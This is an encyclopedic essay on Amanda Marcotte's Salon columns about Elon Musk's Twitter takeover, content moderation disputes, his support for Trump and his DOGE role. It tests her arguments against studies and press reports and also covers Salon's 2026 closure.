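# Amanda Marcotte's Salon columns on Elon Musk, Twitter and the politics of tech billionaires

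## Amanda Marcotte, Salon and her account of right-wing trolling

Amanda Marcotte (born 1977) is an American journalist who writes about feminism and politics from a liberal point of view. She was senior politics writer at Salon, a progressive online magazine, until November 2026, and from 2022 she wrote regularly there about Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk bought the social network Twitter that year, backed Donald Trump for president in 2024 and then worked in Trump's government. Marcotte interpreted these events using an argument from her 2018 book, that the American right had given up on persuading people and turned to trolling, or posting things to provoke an angry reaction.

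### From Pandagon to Salon

Marcotte started out as a political blogger in the early 2000s. In 2004 she won a Koufax Award, a prize for left-leaning bloggers, for her blog Mouse Words, and at about the same time she began writing for the liberal blog Pandagon. She later wrote for Slate and the Guardian. In 2007 Time magazine called her blogging "provocative and profanity-laced" and noted that she was willing to explain policy in detail.

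She soon lost a job because of that style. John Edwards, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, hired her in January 2007 to run his campaign's blog. Conservative bloggers and the Catholic League, a pressure group, objected to some of her posts. She had used vulgar language about the virgin birth and had written that the Church opposed birth control so that women would "bear more tithing Catholics". She had also attacked the men accused of rape in the Duke lacrosse case, who turned out to be innocent. Edwards said the remarks about the Church offended him but kept her on. She resigned anyway, and a few days later wrote in Salon that a "right-wing smear machine" had targeted her. So she had first-hand experience of organised outrage well before she wrote a book about it. Her critics could fairly answer that she had written the posts herself and had been wrong about the Duke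 case.

Marcotte eventually wrote about politics full-time at Salon. Her newsletter there, Standing Room Only, had the same name as a show and podcast she presented for the magazine.

Marcotte's pieces on Musk are opinion columns. She typically took something from that week's news and argued about what it meant, relying on other outlets for the reporting. She sometimes did her own research on other subjects. In April 2025, for example, she tried a prayer app popular with celebrities from MAGA ("Make America Great Again", Trump's slogan and the name of his movement) and wrote about the experience. Her Musk columns, however, are rarely the original evidence for anything he did, and a column based on a mistaken newspaper report will be mistaken too. She added her interpretation of his motives and a guess at what would happen next. She made those guesses quickly, often before anyone could know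 how a story would end, so they are easy to check now, but it is a little unfair to treat them as her settled judgement.

Raw Story, the liberal news site that took over from Pandagon, often republished her columns, as did AlterNet, another site on the left. This gave her readers well beyond Salon's own. A search can therefore turn up the same column on three sites, and a claim that appears on all three still comes from a single author.

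### The thesis of "Troll Nation"

Marcotte published *Troll Nation* in 2018, the second year of Trump's first term. The book is openly partisan, and its subtitle describes the right as "Trump-worshipping monsters".

The book explains why Trump won. Marcotte argued that he was the natural result of what American conservatism had become, while other commentators at the time treated him as an accident or as the voice of people in economic distress. In her account, conservative media, particularly Fox News, had largely stopped making the case for small government or family values and instead stoked resentment of journalists, feminists, professors and city dwellers. She traced this resentment to a loss of status among traditionalist white Americans, who knew they no longer controlled the culture. In her view, conservatives had despaired of winning the argument and fallen back on bad-faith claims,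 conspiracy theories and culture-war rows, and after decades of this their voters were ready for a candidate who offered little else.

A provocation, unlike an argument, can succeed without persuading anyone. An insult or an obvious falsehood works if it makes the other side angry. Supporters enjoy the anger, the angry replies spread the post to people who would never have seen it, and opponents lose time responding. Correcting the falsehood does little good, because the person who posted it was not relying on anyone believing it. The platform can also make money from the quarrel, which matters more when the person who started it owns the platform. The obvious defence is to refuse to engage, and Marcotte had tried that too. In July 2017 she explained in Salon why she had turned down Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host. According to the headline, she had declined to be his "liberal feminist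 punching bag".

Marcotte's evidence is mostly what conservative broadcasters and politicians say to their own audiences. This is decent evidence that provocation is common on the right, but much weaker evidence that it has replaced persuasion. In December 2017 congressional Republicans passed a large tax cut, and throughout Trump's first term they filled the federal courts with conservative judges. Both were old conservative goals, and neither depended on making liberals angry. Marcotte could reply that trolling wins elections and that people with more conventional aims then use the power. That seems plausible to a degree, but it is a more modest claim than the one on the book's cover.

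It is also hard to tell a troll from a believer. Someone who shares a conspiracy theory may be baiting opponents or may think it is true, and the post looks the same either way. If every apparently sincere argument from the right counts as bad faith, nothing could count against the thesis. Musk is a hard case because government decisions affect his businesses and he may well hold the opinions he posts. Cases where anger was all he stood to gain, or where he carried on although it was costing him money, would be better evidence of trolling than angry reactions to his posts, which aren't enough on their own.

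Conservative critics object instead to how she picks her examples. Marks (2026), in *Salon’s Amanda Marcotte’s Obsession With MAGA Needs An Intervention*, accused her of turning "a handful of Christian wife influencers" into evidence that MAGA marriages are miserable. Marcotte's column had nothing to do with Musk, and Marks was writing for a partisan blog that plainly dislikes her, but the objection also reasonably applies to *Troll Nation*. Influencers and television hosts compete for attention, so they are likely to be more provocative than the people who vote the same way. This is mostly not a problem when Marcotte writes about Musk alone, since she is describing one man whose posts anyone can read, but it is a problem when she moves from Musk to tech billionaires in general.

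Marcotte's own tone will not persuade many of the opponents her book calls monsters. It probably wasn't meant to, since she was writing for readers who already agreed with her. Rallying them is different from baiting the other side, but a conservative who reads only the cover could understandably mistake one for the other.

### Musk's public acts, 2022 to 2025

The columns follow the news, so they make more sense with the dates at hand.

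- **April 2022:** Musk offers to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, and the board accepts. In July he tries to withdraw, and Twitter sues to hold him to the deal.
- **October 2022:** He completes the purchase and takes control of the company.
- **July 2023:** He renames Twitter X. In the same month he announces xAI, his artificial intelligence company.
- **July 2024:** He endorses Trump on the day a gunman wounds Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania.
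- **January 2025:** Trump returns to office and sets up the "Department of Government Efficiency", or DOGE, a cost-cutting effort that is not a cabinet department. Musk becomes its public face.
- **May 2025:** Musk leaves his government role.

Marcotte had another year and a half at Salon after that last date.

### The end of Salon

On 5 November 2026, Salon (2026) told readers that it was "ceasing publication" that day, after 31 years. Its farewell letter, excerpted in Tsai's (2026) blog post *Goodbye, Salon*, attributed the decision to changes in "the business realities of independent digital journalism" and said that the magazine's publishing model was "no longer sustainable". The news came as a surprise. Anthony and Noveck (2026), in *Online magazine Salon, an early staple of internet discourse*, reported for the Associated Press that the closure affected 19 full-time employees and a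 handful of contractors. Salon told them it had no immediate plans to take down its archive, so Marcotte's columns remain on its site for now.

Salon had long been short of money. A group of journalists from the San Francisco Examiner, led by David Talbot, launched it in November 1995, and it went public in June 1999 at a valuation of $107 million. Bateman (2026), in *Salon magazine*, an article for the British site UnHerd, pointed out that it never made a profit and had lost $83.6 million by 2005. It later came to depend on Facebook for readers, and when Facebook changed its algorithm, Salon lost 23% of its traffic and more than a third of its revenue in one year. Imbornone (2026), in *So Long, Salon. We'll Miss You*, recalled that its managers tried nearly everything, including a 2018 scheme that let readers block ads if they allowed Salon to use their computers to mine cryptocurrency.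 Two entrepreneurs bought the magazine for $5 million in 2019 and sold it in 2023 to Find.co, a company in Malta that markets cryptocurrency brands.

That last sale seems at odds with how Salon presented itself. Its membership page asked readers to help keep it independent of "the whims of algorithms and ad markets" and of the conglomerates and billionaires who own most American media. Marcotte's columns about Musk fitted that appeal well. But Salon's owner was itself in the technology business, though not a media giant, and could close the magazine in a day.

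Bateman's headline called Salon "another casualty of the clickbait era". Part of the charge is hard to dispute. A magazine whose advertising income depends on visits has good reason to prefer stories that make people angry enough to share them, and Salon more or less admitted the pressure when it complained about algorithms. Salon's taste for provocative stories was also older than Facebook. Talbot told an interviewer in 2001 that its formula was to be a "smart tabloid". Rosenberg (2026), a co-founder who read the magazine's incoming email for its first two years, recalled in *We just wanted to keep writing* that web readers most enjoyed being outraged at Salon's own perceived mistakes.

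Salon's headlines were sometimes wrong. In June 2021 it ran an article by another writer under a headline falsely claiming that a new Florida law would make students and professors register their political views with the state. The article spread widely on Twitter, and in 2022 Salon's executive editor conceded that the headline had given "a misleading impression" and changed it. This doesn't show that Marcotte's own columns were inaccurate, but it does suggest that her headlines deserve less weight than the text under them, and that she worked for a business that gained from some of the same anger she criticised on the right.

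Admirers wrote warmly about Salon, but mostly as it was before Marcotte joined. Marcus (2026), in *The Fire-Hose Style of Journalism*, praised its early look and its "smart, stylish, amusing" prose. Kamiya (2026), in *Remembering Salon*, concluded that the medium that made the magazine possible could not support it, and said he had hardly followed the site since he left in 2007. Raw Story's *Right-wing frenzy as legendary progressive outlet folds* (2026) quoted the technology journalist Casey Newton, who called Salon "once among the best things on the web". It also quoted Glenn Greenwald, who made his name there. He thanked the magazine for never interfering with his work, but added, "I won't comment on what they became." The remaining staff saw more continuity, and said in the Writers Guild of America East's *A Farewell Message from the Salon Union* (2026) that they had worked hard to "continue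 that legacy".

The mood on the right was cheerful about Salon's end. Sexton (2026) titled his piece *Salon Is No More, Pass the Champagne*. Raw Story then led its own coverage with that sort of glee, putting "right-wing frenzy" in the headline of an article that opens with tributes from journalists. This was a small example of how outlets in Marcotte's trade prefer headlines about their opponents' pleasure to ones about their own side's regret.

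The clearest indication so far of where Marcotte will write next comes from Evan Hurst of the liberal political site Wonkette. On 20 November he introduced her as "striking out on her own" and directed his audience to her YouTube channel and her Patreon page, where readers can pay her directly. He mentioned no new employer. Her subject has not changed much. *Evan Hurst And Amanda Marcotte Talk Grand Theft Auto VI* (Hurst and Marcotte, 2026) partly covers the right's anger about a video game and whether Republicans had misjudged their appeal to young men.

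## The Twitter takeover: trolls, moderation and free speech, 2022 to 2023

On 14 April 2022 Musk offered to buy all of Twitter for $54.20 a share, and Marcotte responded in Salon the same day with *Elon Musk’s threat to take over Twitter*. Musk presented the bid as a defence of free speech. He thought Twitter's content moderation (its rules and decisions to remove, limit or restore posts and accounts) was too strict. Marcotte thought it was too lax, and that Twitter had a financial reason to keep it that way. She also saw the price as trolling, because it includes "4.20", a marijuana joke.

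### How a provocation makes money

*Troll Nation* was mostly about politicians and broadcasters. In the April column Marcotte turned to the companies that carry the posts, and described a loop:

1. Someone on the right posts something bigoted, anti-scientific or just wrong.
2. Liberals share it, to express outrage or to show that they know better.
3. The right-wingers count any reaction as a win, because they have upset the liberals.
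4. Onlookers join in. Marcotte had in mind young men who were not committed Republicans but enjoyed seeing liberals annoyed.
5. People argue in the replies and share the post again, some to denounce it and some to celebrate the denunciations. Clicks go up, and so does the company's profit.
6. The most outrageous post gets the most attention, so the next provocation has to be worse. Her example was Republicans who routinely called their opponents paedophiles.

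She called the process "well-documented", but the column offers little evidence for it. She pointed to the daily top ten posts on Facebook, which right-wing commentators did often dominate. The best-known lists ranked posts by reactions and shares, and Facebook replied that the most widely seen posts were different and mostly not political. She also said people listened to Joe Rogan's podcast in the hope of annoying liberals, which seems unlikely because episodes run about three hours.

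Researchers have tested parts of the loop more carefully. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the other political side raised the odds of a share by 67%. That fits Marcotte's claim that hostility spreads, but people who follow a politician mostly agree with him, so much of this sharing probably expressed approval. A provocation may therefore spread without the outraged opponents in her second step.

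Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, four months after Musk bought Twitter, they used a browser extension to compare the tweets the algorithm chose for about 800 users with the tweets those users would have seen in time order. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in time order, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. The users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. So the ranking favoured angry posts, as Marcotte said, though more than half of the political tweets in time order were angry too.

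The most direct evidence on X comes from an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed engaged more, saw more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and began to follow conservative activists. Their opinions shifted to the right on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump, but their party allegiance did not change. This supports Marcotte's suspicion that the platform helped the right, but it fits less well with her wider argument that right-wing posting had replaced persuasion, because some of the posting apparently did persuade people.

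Marcotte's loop also overlooks harassment that the right didn't start. In *Elon Musk Is Not the Enemy* (2022), Cathy Young, a writer for the anti-Trump site The Bulwark, complained about critics with this political blind spot. She recalled a pile-on of December 2013, when Twitter users hounded a woman who had posted a joke about AIDS and Africa. The woman meant to mock white complacency, but readers took her literally, and she lost her job before her plane landed. Outraged sharing did the damage, and no right-wing troll had started it. Young also cited a 2021 Pew survey in which men and women, and black and white Americans, reported online harassment at fairly similar rates, although women reported more sexual harassment. Marcotte acknowledged that Twitter was "already insufferable" before Musk took over, but she blamed the right for nearly all of it.

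### The limit on trolling

Marcotte argued that trolling is profitable for a platform only up to a point. People put up with trolls because they also hope to talk to someone "smart and decent", but they leave when the abuse becomes too much. The trolls then have nobody to annoy and leave as well. She thought this was why Gab, Parler and Trump's Truth Social, which catered to people Twitter had banned, attracted so few users. Musk's plans might therefore upset the balance between trolls and other users and destroy Twitter, which she said might not be a bad thing.

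The technology blog Techdirt made much the same point about moderation in *Elon Discovers When Content Moderation Makes Sense*, arguing that nobody really wants a platform without some fairly basic rules and that some "free speech" sites learned this too late to survive. The comparison with Gab and Parler is weaker than it looks, however, because those sites had to attract a general audience from nothing and could fail if ordinary people never came, while Twitter already had one. Its users had spent years collecting followers and contacts they could not take with them. That makes people slow to leave, so an established site can last a long time.

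A week after Musk took control of Twitter, Marcotte (2022) criticized his plan to sell the blue check mark in *Elon Musk’s “blue check” debacle*. Twitter had until then given the badge free to public figures and journalists whose identity it had confirmed, an arrangement Musk called a "lords & peasants" system. Marcotte, who had a badge through Salon, replied that it mainly served readers, who could use it to judge whether to trust a post. She wrote that if anyone could buy it, "scam artists" would pay and people with professional reputations would not, and that Twitter would lose its reason to exist as it erased the difference between trolls and everyone else.

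The first part of that forecast came true in about a week. By 11 November, impostors with paid badges had offered free insulin as the drug company Eli Lilly and shown Mario making a rude gesture as Nintendo, as Fast Company's *Elon Musk is going about policing hate speech on Twitter all wrong* (2022) reported. The libertarian magazine Reason was generally impatient with Musk's critics, but in *Twitter Was Toxic Long Before Musk Took Over* its writer also predicted that paid badges would give bots and trolls more room. Marcotte thought only resentful conservatives saw the badge as a mark of status, while Reason's writer thought it had real prestige, which charging for it would spoil.

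### The free-speech argument of December 2022

In mid-December Twitter suspended several journalists who covered Musk, from outlets including the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN. Musk said they had endangered him by sharing his private jet's location. Most had reported on, or linked to, an account that tracked the jet using public flight data. He held two polls on whether to let them back, lost both, and restored most of the accounts. He then briefly suspended Taylor Lorenz, a Post columnist who had asked him for comment.

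Marcotte's column of 19 December used the episode to attack the idea of "cancel culture", a disputed label, mostly used by critics, for punishing people socially or professionally for what they say. Taken out of its jokes, Marcotte's argument runs like this:

- Musk promised a "digital town square" for a wide range of beliefs, and then removed reporters whose work he disliked.
- Racist and anti-gay ideas are not forbidden knowledge. They ruled many societies for centuries, people argued against them at great personal cost, and the ideas lost.
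- Twitter had banned the far-right users whom Musk was now restoring for harassment, lies or incitement to violence, and not for reasoned debate.
- So most complaints about censorship from the right are really complaints about criticism.

She then argued that it was the right that feared persuasive ideas, citing the removal of books about racism and gay people from schools.

The first premise is mostly sound. Other journalists read the suspensions similarly, and the Columbia Journalism Review wrote that Musk had acted "seemingly because he didn't like what they were writing about". But Marcotte left out the reason Musk gave, so a reader of her column alone would not know that his motive was disputed. She could have argued that his reason was a pretext, since flight data are public and some of the journalists had only reported the story.

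Marcotte's conclusion fits Musk better than it fits everyone else who complains of censorship. The Popehat Report, a newsletter about law and free speech, later made a similar case about him. It argued that he sincerely saw advertisers as a threat to free speech because they left after he endorsed an antisemitic post. Those companies were exercising their right to choose where to advertise. But Musk's inconsistency doesn't establish what the "vast majority" of complaints are about. Marcotte needed a sample of complaints to support that claim, but she relied on a handful of famous people, including a comedian booed by his audience.

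### Banning conduct and banning ideas

The second premise, that bigoted ideas lose whenever people debate them openly, also makes it harder for her to explain why Twitter needed to keep them out.

Marcotte's answer, in the third premise, is that Twitter was punishing what people did, and banning someone for making threats doesn't stop their opinions from circulating. The distinction is reasonable and covers many of the cases. Musk announced a "general amnesty" on 24 November 2022, and *A Preview of Post Amnesty Twitter* (Benton, Lu and colleagues, 2022) described the accounts covered by the amnesty as suspended for violent threats, harassment and misinformation. A later example is the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, who falsely called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. Twitter banned him in 2018 under its "abusive behavior policy", according to George Washington University's *Elon Musk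 Restores Conspiracy Theorist Alex Jones’ Account on X* (2023). Musk reinstated him in December 2023 after 70% of voters in a poll supported it.

The word "lies" is a problem because a moderator has to decide what is true before calling something a lie, but can often recognise a threat without taking a view on politics. Twitter's staff made such decisions about Covid-19, where official advice changed and some dissenters were doctors. In December 2022 Musk gave internal records to a few sympathetic writers, who published them as the "Twitter Files". The journalist Bari Weiss used them to report that employees had secretly limited the reach of some accounts. Public, a newsletter that shared her view of the old management, listed a conservative activist, a talk-show host and a "Covid-dissenting doctor" among the targets. Limiting a doctor's reach because of his views on lockdowns looks much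 more like moderating an idea than punishing conduct.

Young had raised another hard case in May, before the Files came out. Twitter had locked the account of the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, for naming Rachel Levine, a transgender health official, "Man of the Year". Twitter's defenders could argue that the post was conduct because it abused a particular person. But Young pointed out that the rule against "misgendering" could also apply to general statements about sex and gender, and so favoured one side of an ongoing dispute. She thought the rules were too opaque, and their enforcement too haphazard, for anyone to tell whether Twitter was biased against conservatives.

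The Twitter Files did not settle that question either. They contained less about government pressure than some of their promoters suggested. Capitalisn't's *What's actually in the Twitter Files* (2023) noted that Matt Taibbi, the journalist who wrote the first instalment, said he had seen no evidence of government involvement in Twitter's decision to block a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop. The Atlantic's *The Twitter Files Are a Missed Opportunity* compared the dispute to *Rashomon*, a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one incident. The Bulwark's *Blue Check Trainwreck* said there may be no accurate answer to how much left-wing bias there was in the old enforcement.

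*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended by the following July as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also shared many more links to unreliable news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged which sites were unreliable. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced the gap. The study is good support for Marcotte's third premise, but it cannot rule out bias or show why Twitter suspended any particular person.

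Another problem is that any owner can claim to be punishing conduct, as Musk did when he accused the suspended journalists of endangering him. In *Savor the Great Musk Panic*, written in spring 2022, Taibbi said he had warned people for years that if they asked "unaccountable billionaires" to police speech, the wrong billionaire would end up in charge. He also accused Musk's critics of wanting a monopoly on speech abuses. His point about power was good, but it applied to Musk too. After the journalists were suspended, the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan criticised Taibbi for publishing more of the Files while ignoring the suspensions. Taibbi quoted the complaint in his newsletter, Racket News, and mocked Hasan for it.

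Young, Taibbi and Reason's writer were answering this general kind of criticism without naming Marcotte. Young and Taibbi both used a New York Times essay by Elizabeth Spiers, the founding editor of Gawker, as their example. Some of their charges don't apply to Marcotte, who disliked the old Twitter and did not want to keep it as it was.

Marcotte had given a better defence of moderation in April than in December. She wrote in Salon in April that free speech can flourish only with a certain amount of what its critics call cancel culture. If abuse drives people off a platform, they can no longer speak there, so an owner who removes the abusers may end up with more speech overall. This argument holds whether or not bigoted ideas lose debates, and it doesn't depend on calling every ban a punishment for conduct. But she didn't discuss users who leave because an opinion disgusts them, however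 politely someone expresses it. The same reasoning would let a platform remove that opinion.

### Who left and who stayed

Marcotte kept to her forecast through 2023. In May she wrote about Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who launched his presidential campaign on Twitter in a live audio event that broke down repeatedly. In *Meatball in the machine*, Marcotte (2023) predicted that the campaign would end as it began, in "abject but hilarious failure". DeSantis withdrew the following January, after one nominating contest.

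Two months later Musk renamed the company X. In *Elon Musk's absurd Twitter rebrand*, Marcotte (2023) now called her limit the "troll-to-normie ratio" and explained why she thought Musk was ignoring it. She argued that he spent so much time online with far-right admirers that he had come to think most people agreed with them. She drew on the journalist David Neiwert, who had told her that authoritarian personalities wildly overestimate their popular support. Her explanation is plausible but can't be verified, and Musk may simply have liked their company. She also made a firmer forecast than in 2022, writing that Musk was "in all probability" speeding up the "death throes" of a business already in bad shape.

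Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, studied posts from January 2022 to June 2023 and found that the weekly rate of hate speech stayed about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase, until at least May 2023. Likes on hateful posts doubled. The rise began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy. Reason's writer had dismissed an early report that use of one racial slur had jumped by almost 500%, attributing it to trolls testing the new owner and not to "some sort of new normal". That may have been right about the spike, but hate speech overall remained higher for months.

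Some of the people Marcotte expected to leave Twitter left or at least went quiet. In June 2023, after Musk and Rogan joined a public quarrel with the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez, scientists said that abuse was forcing them off the site, though Hotez still hoped to stay (Mikhail, 2023, *After Elon Musk, Joe Rogan vaccine Twitter brawl*). *The Vibes Are Off* (Bisbee and Munger, 2024) gives firmer evidence from more than 15,700 accounts belonging to economists, political scientists, sociologists and psychologists, who became less active after Musk bought Twitter. Those with the old blue check cut back most on writing new posts, much as Marcotte had predicted, but they kept replying and sharing at about the same rate as the others.

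The political balance on Twitter changed even more. In April 2022, Marcotte observed that Democrats used Twitter more than Republicans did, and warned of what might happen if that changed. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared two large national election surveys and found that posting on the platform had swung by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats towards Republicans.

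Yet the share of American adults who said they used the site fell only slightly in Pew's surveys, from 23% in 2021, when it was still called Twitter, to 21% in 2025, when it was called X. These figures count anyone who uses the site at all, so they would not show whether people were visiting less often. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated in January 2026 that Threads, a rival from Facebook's owner Meta, had passed X in daily users on phones, with about 141 million to X's 125 million, though X was still far ahead on the web.

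Advertisers reacted much more sharply than users. In November 2023 Musk endorsed a post that accused Jews of promoting hatred of white people, and large companies stopped advertising. He called the charge of antisemitism "bogus" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says labeling him antisemitic is ‘bogus’*). Internal documents suggested that X could lose up to $75 million by the end of the year (The Washington Times, 2023), though X disputed the figure. In 2025 the research firm Emarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would grow that year for the first time since 2021, to about $2.3 billion. Twitter took in about $4.5 billion in 2021.

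Losing half its advertising might have put an ordinary company out of business. Marcotte's limit applies only if the owner needs the money that ordinary users bring in, and Musk was rich enough to do without it for years. She had partly recognized this in April 2022, when she wrote that he had bought his first stake to serve the trolls and not the other shareholders. If so, he had little reason to stop when the trolling began to cost him money.

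## Musk's support for Trump and the DOGE period, 2022 to 2025

Most explanations of Musk's readiness to lose money on Twitter are about his politics. In 2022 Marcotte denied that his politics were "complicated", at a time when many reporters disagreed. That December Jeremy Peters of the New York Times wrote that Musk had long made his politics "tricky to pin down", though Peters also listed evidence for the opposite view. The liberal blog Lawyers, Guns & Money answered him with a post titled *Uncomplicated*. Less than two years later Musk was campaigning with Trump, so Marcotte had judged the direction of his politics correctly, though it is harder to say why he went that way.

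### Why Musk moved to the right

Musk says he voted for Joe Biden in 2020. In May 2022 he announced that the Democrats had become "the party of division & hate" and that he would now vote Republican. On the eve of that year's midterms he gave a milder reason, arguing that shared power restrains both parties and that a Democratic president should therefore have a Republican Congress (quoted in Bond and Allyn, 2024, *2 years in, Trump surrogate Elon Musk has remade X*). He had dropped that position by 2024, when he paid to elect both a Republican president and a Republican Congress. By then he was calling Trump the only candidate "to preserve democracy in America", according to ABC News' *Elon Musk makes first appearance at Trump rally*.

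Other accounts stress things that happened to Musk. In spring 2020 health officials closed Tesla's California factory, and Musk called the lockdown orders "fascist". In August 2021 Biden invited General Motors, Ford and Stellantis to the White House to promote electric vehicles but left out Tesla, which sold far more of them in America than the other three combined. The White House said it had invited the three largest employers of United Auto Workers members. Tesla has no union, and Musk complained about the snub for years. Talking Points Memo's *Elon Musk and the Narcissism/Radicalization Maelstrom* (2022) described a more gradual process, in which Musk bought Twitter out of sympathy with the campaign against "cancel culture" and then radicalised in public.

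Marcotte put much less weight on events. In 2023 she blamed the far-right people Musk associated with online. In 2024 she wrote about his resentment, first of women who ignored men's opinions and then of experts. By May 2025 she thought he was addicted to power and attention, and a week later she stressed his companies' need for subsidies. Musk could have all these motives, so the columns do not contradict each other. But with so many motives to choose from, Marcotte could explain almost anything he did, and most of them are feelings she could not observe.

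Her explanations also don't show why Musk changed when he did, since he presumably had much the same personality when he voted for Biden. Specific events explain the timing better, but a missed invitation seems too small to explain everything that followed, and Trump was promising to scrap Biden's electric-car policies. Gradual radicalisation fits both when Musk changed and how much, because each quarrel with liberals could have won him new admirers on the right. Marcotte wrote something fairly close to this in 2023, and it is probably her best explanation.

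### The 2024 campaign

Musk endorsed Trump on X soon after the shooting in Butler in July 2024. When Trump returned to Butler in October, Musk joined him, jumped around on the stage and declared himself "Dark MAGA", as CJR's *Elon Musk is ‘all in, baby’ for Trump* (2024) recounted.

Between those two events, Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and signed herself "Childless Cat Lady", mocking an insult used by Trump's running mate, JD Vance. Musk replied on X, offering to give her a child and guard her cats. In *Taylor Swift's "Childless Cat Lady" endorsement of Kamala Harris*, Marcotte (2024) called this sexual harassment and described Musk as the "avatar" of a wider anger among Trump's male supporters. In her view, women no longer felt obliged to care what men thought of them, and these men were lashing out because they could not change that.

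Marcotte also wrote approvingly that Swift had "trolled" Vance. *Troll Nation* treats trolling as a method of the right, but here a liberal celebrity used it to good effect. Marcotte could answer that Swift gave her reasons first and the joke last. But if trolling can accompany persuasion, Republicans might also be combining the two.

In *Donald Trump, Elon Musk and an American masculinity crisis*, published in The New York Times, Zeynep Tufekci also connected the alliance with masculinity, but she described it as a bargain. Musk would get a large platform, perhaps some control over parts of the government and favours for his businesses, and Trump would get help turning out young men. Her account is easier to test because it depends less on Musk's feelings, and Trump did give Musk a role in government.

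Musk's spending came to $288 million, according to the Washington Post's final tally of federal filings. Most of it went to America PAC, a group he had founded to support Trump. In her June 2025 column *Trump’s fight with Musk reveals MAGA’s biggest delusion*, Marcotte wrote that Trump's narrow win was "no doubt due in large part to Musk". She cited his money and his success in persuading secular young men to join a movement with a Christian nationalist base. Musk said that week that Trump would have lost without him, which Marcotte thought was probably true.

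Trump would have lost without Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which he won by about 230,000 votes in all. Musk's money could have moved that many votes, but the evidence that it did is thin. America PAC ran "perhaps the most ambitious" independent turnout effort for Trump, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside Elon Musk’s plan to trigger a ‘red wave’ for Trump*. Yet dozens of Republican officials and activists in battleground states told the Associated Press that they had rarely or never seen its canvassers (ABC News' *GOP in swing states say they see scant signs of groups door-knocking*). In October Reuters reported that the group was missing its targets in some states and investigating claims that canvassers had lied about how many voters they reached (cited in Political Wire's *Trump’s Ground Game Sputters*, 2024). The day before the vote, Washington Monthly (2024) argued that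 a contest decided by turnout would be bad for Trump. He won anyway, so the canvassing was either better than it looked or less important than people thought.

The results suggest that Musk's money mattered less. The country as a whole swung about six points towards Trump compared with 2020, and most of the battleground states, where America PAC concentrated its work, swung by less. Something much broader was therefore helping Trump. Musk's money may still have had an effect, since the Democrats were also spending heavily in those states.

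Marcotte's second reason is more plausible, though her "no doubt" is too strong. Pew found that men under 50 split almost evenly in 2024 after favouring Biden by ten points in 2020. Joe Rogan, whose podcast has a huge audience of young men, endorsed Trump on the eve of the election and said Musk had made the most compelling case for him. But prices had risen sharply under Biden, and many groups over which Musk had no special influence also shifted toward Trump.

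Musk tried again in April 2025. His side put at least $21 million into a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and he campaigned there in person, but his candidate lost by ten points. Riccardi and Beaumont (2025), in *Elon Musk defeated in Wisconsin Supreme Court race*, called Musk "the real loser". A court election without Trump on the ballot is a poor guide to a presidential one, but the result suggests that Musk's money and presence could not win a close state on their own.

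### The "powerless" committee

A week after the election, Trump announced that Musk and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy would lead the "Department of Government Efficiency". Lawfare noted that his statement described an outside advisory body. Musk soon began sharing posts on X that named federal employees and mocked their job titles. One listed climate officials at three departments, including one in the Energy Department's loan office, which had supported Tesla with $465 million in 2010 (Reader Supported News' *Federal Employees Targeted by Elon Musk Face Barrage of Harassment*). Several federal employees told CNN they feared for their safety.

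On 4 December, Marcotte (2024) argued in *Elon Musk's Twitter harassment of federal employees* that the harassment was a sign of weakness. She wrote that presidential advisory committees have no real power and that presidents often use them to look busy while doing nothing. Musk could not fire anyone, she argued, so he was trying to bully people into leaving. She told federal workers not to "obey in advance", a phrase from the historian Timothy Snyder, and added that cutting their jobs would save very little because their salaries are a small part of the budget.

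Fortune (2024) made the same judgement about DOGE's powers, warning that Musk could fire people instantly at his own companies but would have no such authority in Washington. Marcotte conceded that it was reasonable to worry that DOGE would have more power than most such committees, because Trump liked to work through unofficial advisers.

The caveat proved more accurate than the argument. Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025 established DOGE by renaming an existing White House technology office, rather than by creating an outside committee. It ordered every agency to set up a DOGE team and give DOGE full access to its unclassified records and computer systems. DOGE still had no legal power to dismiss anyone, but it had this access and the president's support, and agency heads who wanted to keep their jobs usually did what it asked.

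The government later made a claim very like Marcotte's in its own defense in court. In February 2025 a White House official swore that Musk was only an adviser, with no formal authority to make government decisions. In March a federal judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably exercised real power in shutting down the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and had probably violated the Constitution by doing so. An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. By then Marcotte had changed her mind. Early that year Salon ran her column *Elon Musk's troll takeover is no joke* with a summary that called DOGE an "illegal government takeover".

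In her December column, Marcotte correctly predicted that Musk would try to make people quit, but she thought the method would fail. In January, about two million federal employees received an email offering them pay through September if they resigned. *2 million government employees received an email* (Burleigh, 2025) notes that its subject line, "Fork in the Road", was the one Musk had used with Twitter's staff in 2022. A judge paused the deadline, then let the offer go ahead. About 154,000 people eventually accepted it or a later version, far more than the government dismissed outright.

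Musk had named federal employees himself, but when the names of DOGE's staff became public in February, he called it illegal, and the top federal prosecutor in Washington, D.C., threatened legal action, as Common Dreams reported.

### Jobs, courts and savings

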